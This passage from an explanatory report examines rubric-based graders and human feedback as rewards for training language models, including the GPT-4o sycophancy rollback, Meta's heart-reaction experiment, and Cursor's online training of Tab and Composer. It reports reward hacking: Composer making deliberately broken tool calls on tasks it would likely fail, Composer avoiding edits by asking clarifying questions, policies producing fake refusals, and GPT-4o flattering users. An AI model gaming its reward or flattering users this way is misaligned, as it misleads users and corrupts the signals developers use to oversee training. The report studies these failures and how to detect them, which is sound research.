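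*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an accuracy gap of about 27 percentage points between criteria written by people and criteria written by models when the same judge applies both. This supports paying experts to write scoring guides.

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Tencent, provides the most direct comparison with human experts. The researchers had the grader judge each criterion five times for each of 16 responses. A criterion reliably separates two responses if one passes all five times and the other fails all five, but a difference of three passes to two is probably noise. On health questions, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal.

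The method keeps a criterion only if the differences between responses are probably at least as large as the noise left after averaging. Three human experts assessed 100 samples from training on each of two benchmarks. The filtered signal agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time with all four graders tested. Without the filter, agreement was 11 to 26 points lower, at roughly 70% to 90%. Much of the disagreement between graders and experts therefore came from inconsistent grading, which more computing can reduce. The extra judgments ran in parallel and added less than 3% to training time.

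Making the grader give the same answer every time did not have this effect. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from its output, its verdicts became more stable, but agreement with the experts was more than 15% lower than with full reasoning. The study measured agreement on individual criteria, so it does not show whether experts would have preferred the trained policy's whole answers.

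### When the true judge is a model

Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b as the true judge, but when Mahmoud and colleagues used it as a grader, their panel rejected about a fifth of the criteria it newly credited. A gap measured against a model shows only how far the grader departs from that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* identifies a second source of overoptimization that the design leaves out, the mismatch between the true judge's labels and what people want.

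*Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores the size of the gap between the two judges and considers only whether it widens during training, because a fixed bias in either judge cannot widen it. This guards against a true judge that is always too strict or too lenient, but not against a weakness that both judges share. A policy that exploits a shared weakness raises both judges' scores at once, as happened with the fake refusals.

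A panel from several companies makes shared weaknesses less likely, but its members may have learned from similar text and human preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human graders in medicine and science. Its members had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, which the paper describes as within the range of agreement between people. The check covered individual criteria, so it does not validate the panel's overall preference for the untrained model.

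Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias in the grader so that they can see when the policy begins to exploit it, without needing a true judge. The method gives clear results for planted biases but cannot reveal biases that nobody has thought of.

It is hard to tell whether these experiments, as a group, overstate or understate the gap. They understate it when the model standing in for human judges shares the grader's blind spots. Most of the studies also used small policies and graders, which may make the gap look larger than it would be in a leading laboratory. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that so few studies use people because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run.

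### Measured remedies

Stronger graders help the most consistently. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. In judgments without criteria, overall quality still declined when training used the strong grader, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

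**Ensembles** combine the scores of several graders. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to do this: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose four graders each give an honest answer 7 and give a deceptive one 9, 9, 9 and 3. The deceptive answer scores higher on the average, 7.5 to 7, but the honest one scores higher when the lowest score is used, 7 to 3. The honest answer also scores higher under the third method with a multiplier of 0.1, 7 to 6.8.

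None of these methods helps if all four graders overrate the deceptive answer. Mahmoud and colleagues' two graders made a nearly identical mix of mistakes, which suggests that shared errors are common, although both graders came from the same company. Wolf and colleagues describe the earlier gains from ensembles as limited.

Stopping early keeps the gain made before the true score peaks, but the developer has to know when that happens. The grader's own score can't be used to find the peak because it usually keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, and did not lead to a better policy at any given KL distance from the initial policy.

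Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no judge. The policy writes answers with the criteria in view, and the software compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy has absorbed the criteria. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it tracks only what the criteria contain. With the strong grader, it was still improving at the end of training, when judges who were not given the criteria preferred the untrained model.

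Expert audits could supply the missing signal. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their policies on 300 prompts every 25 steps, or 18 times in 450 steps. Having an expert review each of those 5,400 outputs at $86 would have cost about $464,000. A pass rate near 50%, measured on 300 outputs, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the audit would detect a large fall but could miss a small one. Detecting gross failures takes far fewer reviews. Reviewing 100 of the Llama policy's outputs would cost $8,600 at the same price, and a single fake refusal would have been enough to reveal the problem. The experts could also work at their own pace without delaying training, because their reviews would only determine which saved version of the policy to keep.

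## Human feedback in deployed systems

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Any of them could rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, at no cost to the company. Some developers train on these ratings, which are the closest thing to direct human reward at scale. Paid experts, by contrast, spend much of their time writing the criteria that automated graders apply.

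### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

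The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. In its first statement, a few days earlier, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

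Adding user ratings to the reward can favor flattery over frankness even when the ratings have a modest weight. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

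OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. This test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model before release said the new version's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

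A few experts had noticed a problem that a much larger number of ratings concealed. The incident cannot show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the sycophancy, because several things changed at once and OpenAI has not published results for versions that differ in only one of them. OpenAI also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

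### Meta's test with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a user signal on Meta's chatbot, a heart emoji that users could attach to a response. About one response in a thousand received a heart, which is too few to score individual rollouts, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely a response was to get one. They trained it on a million responses, of which 100,000 had hearts. At the natural rate, it takes about 100 million responses to collect that many hearts.

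By the usual tests, hearts were a good signal. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same weights on helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Training lasted about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128, and the software picked the best of four responses each time. If the batch size counts prompts, the reward models scored about 5 million responses for each version, nearly as many as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run.

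| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often used a heart to close a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also had a more cheerful tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

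Since only the weight differed, the heart reward must have caused these changes. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, although hearts and thumbs are different signals and the two companies trained different models.

The experiment also shows how little information a casual reaction carries. In the live test, each version answered a million prompts but received only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

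### Cursor's training on programmers' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used human reactions directly as the reward. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report more than 400 million requests a day in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. That is about 4,600 a second, compared with 7.5 rewards a second for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although many requests lead to no suggestion and so get no human reaction.

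In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The programmer sees only one suggestion at a time, so there is no group of sixteen attempts. The actual reward also depends on the size of the edit and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

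This method needs data from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes an hour and a half to two hours, during which Cursor receives 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the number of requests did not change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from dropping suggestions they would have rejected.

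With Tab, people directly reward reinforcement learning at scale, and many of them are qualified. A programmer knows what the next line should do, quickly decides whether to accept the suggested edit, and would have made that decision anyway. But accepting an edit shows only that it looked right at the time, and the reward stays at 0.75 even if a bug in the edit surfaces a month later.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs tests before release. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.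 The reward is noisy even with this much data, so each update needs a large batch.

Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%, an attempt with no broken calls averages −0.6, while a discarded one counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of responses with edits.

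Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because users notice when their work isn't getting done. Their argument is fair for the two exploits they describe, which took advantage of how software turned reactions into rewards. The fault in the GPT-4o update was different, because many users really did like the answers.

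Users will also give feedback less often as tasks get longer. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours at a time, so users would respond less frequently, but to finished work. Users also provide only some of Composer's rewards. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one type, the model has to rebuild a feature that another agent removed from a codebase, and tests check the result.

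User behavior can also help correct an automated reward. Cognition, which makes coding agents, looked at how long users took to switch away from its bug-checking agent after starting it, and used such statistics to bring the training reward closer to what users wanted. These users were testing early versions in-house, so the company could also ask them what was wrong.

### What experts write and check

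Users can't replace experts in judging a legal memo or a treatment plan, so developers still pay professionals for that judgment, mostly in a form they can reuse. For *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers for The Verge and New York Magazine. He traces this practice to industry concerns that grading chatbots' answers had produced models that sounded smart but were unreliable, except at programming. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in other fields.

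The work now has many stages. Some people spend several hours per task writing a request, an ideal answer and a checklist that defines that answer. Others review the checklists, apply them to chatbots' answers, or write out the reasoning that leads to the ideal answer. Clients often want only tasks that their current model fails. For some projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers invent a company and spend days producing a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. Another team then uses these documents to set tasks for a model.

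Developers buy this work in batches. In Dzieza's account, a laboratory finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a data company to recruit chemists. Once the chemists have delivered enough tasks, the job stops until the laboratory sees how the data affected the model. This schedule is hard on the workers, but it lets training continue without waiting for an expert to finish reading.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, from the data company Surge AI, describes how experts write criteria for training. The expert first reads several model responses and restates what the user wants and why. For example, a user might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary.

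The author then tests each criterion on the automated judge.

1. The author grades a reference response by hand and compares the result with the judge's verdict.
2. If the two disagree, the author looks for an ambiguity in the criterion and rewrites it.
3. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too.

In one case, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The author reworded the criterion to prohibit repeating stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. For factual criteria, authors include the correct answer so that the judge does not have to recall it. A second expert reviews the finished work, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement.

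*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts prepared this way raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points. The model's scores on two outside benchmarks also rose by 8 to 10 points. Surge AI sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result. The procedure audits the grader carefully, but only before training and on responses the author has seen or edited, so it can't test the grader on answers the policy learns to write later.

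Some people still grade individual outputs. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors use detailed criteria to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. Graders can have little time for each output. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) relays a Guardian interview with a rater of Google's AI products who had 15 minutes, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Contractors rarely know who the client is or what their work is for, so their accounts cannot show whether a grade was used as a reward, as a training example for a grader, or as part of a test.

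Time pressure can also affect the criteria. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her target time per task had dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to make her requests harder, which the data companies forbid. A developer that pays for an expert's judgment may then get some of a model's judgment instead.

### How far one set of criteria goes

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI trained GLM 4.6 as a customer support agent for a fictional seller of computer parts. Experts wrote 1,000 training tasks with criteria for each. The model went through the tasks once, making 16 attempts at each, and a judge model rewarded every attempt with the share of the criteria it met. The 1,000 sets of criteria were therefore enough to reward 16,000 attempts. The share of held-out tasks on which the model met every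 criterion rose from 25% to 37%.

If each task and its criteria took four hours to write and review, in line with the several hours that Dzieza's workers describe, the whole set would take 4,000 hours. Grading all 16,000 rollouts at 109 minutes each, the average for a first professional review, would take about 29,000 hours, or seven times as long. But if one expert graded all sixteen rollouts for a task and needed only ten minutes for each one after the first, grading would take about 4,300 hours. Writing criteria might therefore save hardly any expert time for a single pass.

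Experts save time because the criteria they write for a task can be reused for every attempt at it. If the criteria take four hours to write and the policy makes 67 attempts at each task, about the average in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, the expert spends 3.6 minutes per attempt. At 1,000 attempts, this falls to 14 seconds. The same criteria can also work for trial runs and later models.

Reusing criteria has limits, because the policy may learn to meet all of them whether or not it does the job well. After one pass, GLM 4.6 still failed 63% of the held-out tasks, so most of Mehta and colleagues' criteria could probably have been used for much more training.

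As models improve, experts also find it harder to write new tasks that are useful for training. The Information described an expert who could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do. For GPT-5, he could think of only one or two. Dzieza describes a linguist, possibly the same person, who was lucky to produce one a week by late 2025, shortly before the project ended. If 100 experts each wrote one or two tasks a week, they would need five to ten weeks to write 1,000.

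### What developers have not disclosed

Developers publish little about how much expert work goes into a large training run. Dzieza reports that about half a dozen AI companies award contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each for this kind of data. These sums do not separate work on rewards from work on tests. Xiaomi has published its spending on graders, but that figure excludes any human labor that went into the criteria.

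It is also unclear how often developers refresh their graders. Ye and Benton did so every few hundred steps. The batches of work that Dzieza describes could be part of a similar cycle in commercial training, but a laboratory that was only buying new tasks would also alternate between orders and pauses.

Developers also don't usually report how often experts overrule an automated grader, or how often a company overrules its experts. The GPT-4o update is a rare public example of a company overruling its experts. OpenAI has since promised to block a release based on its testers' judgment, even when A/B tests look good. To tell whether it keeps that promise, outsiders would need to know how often the testers object and how the company responds.
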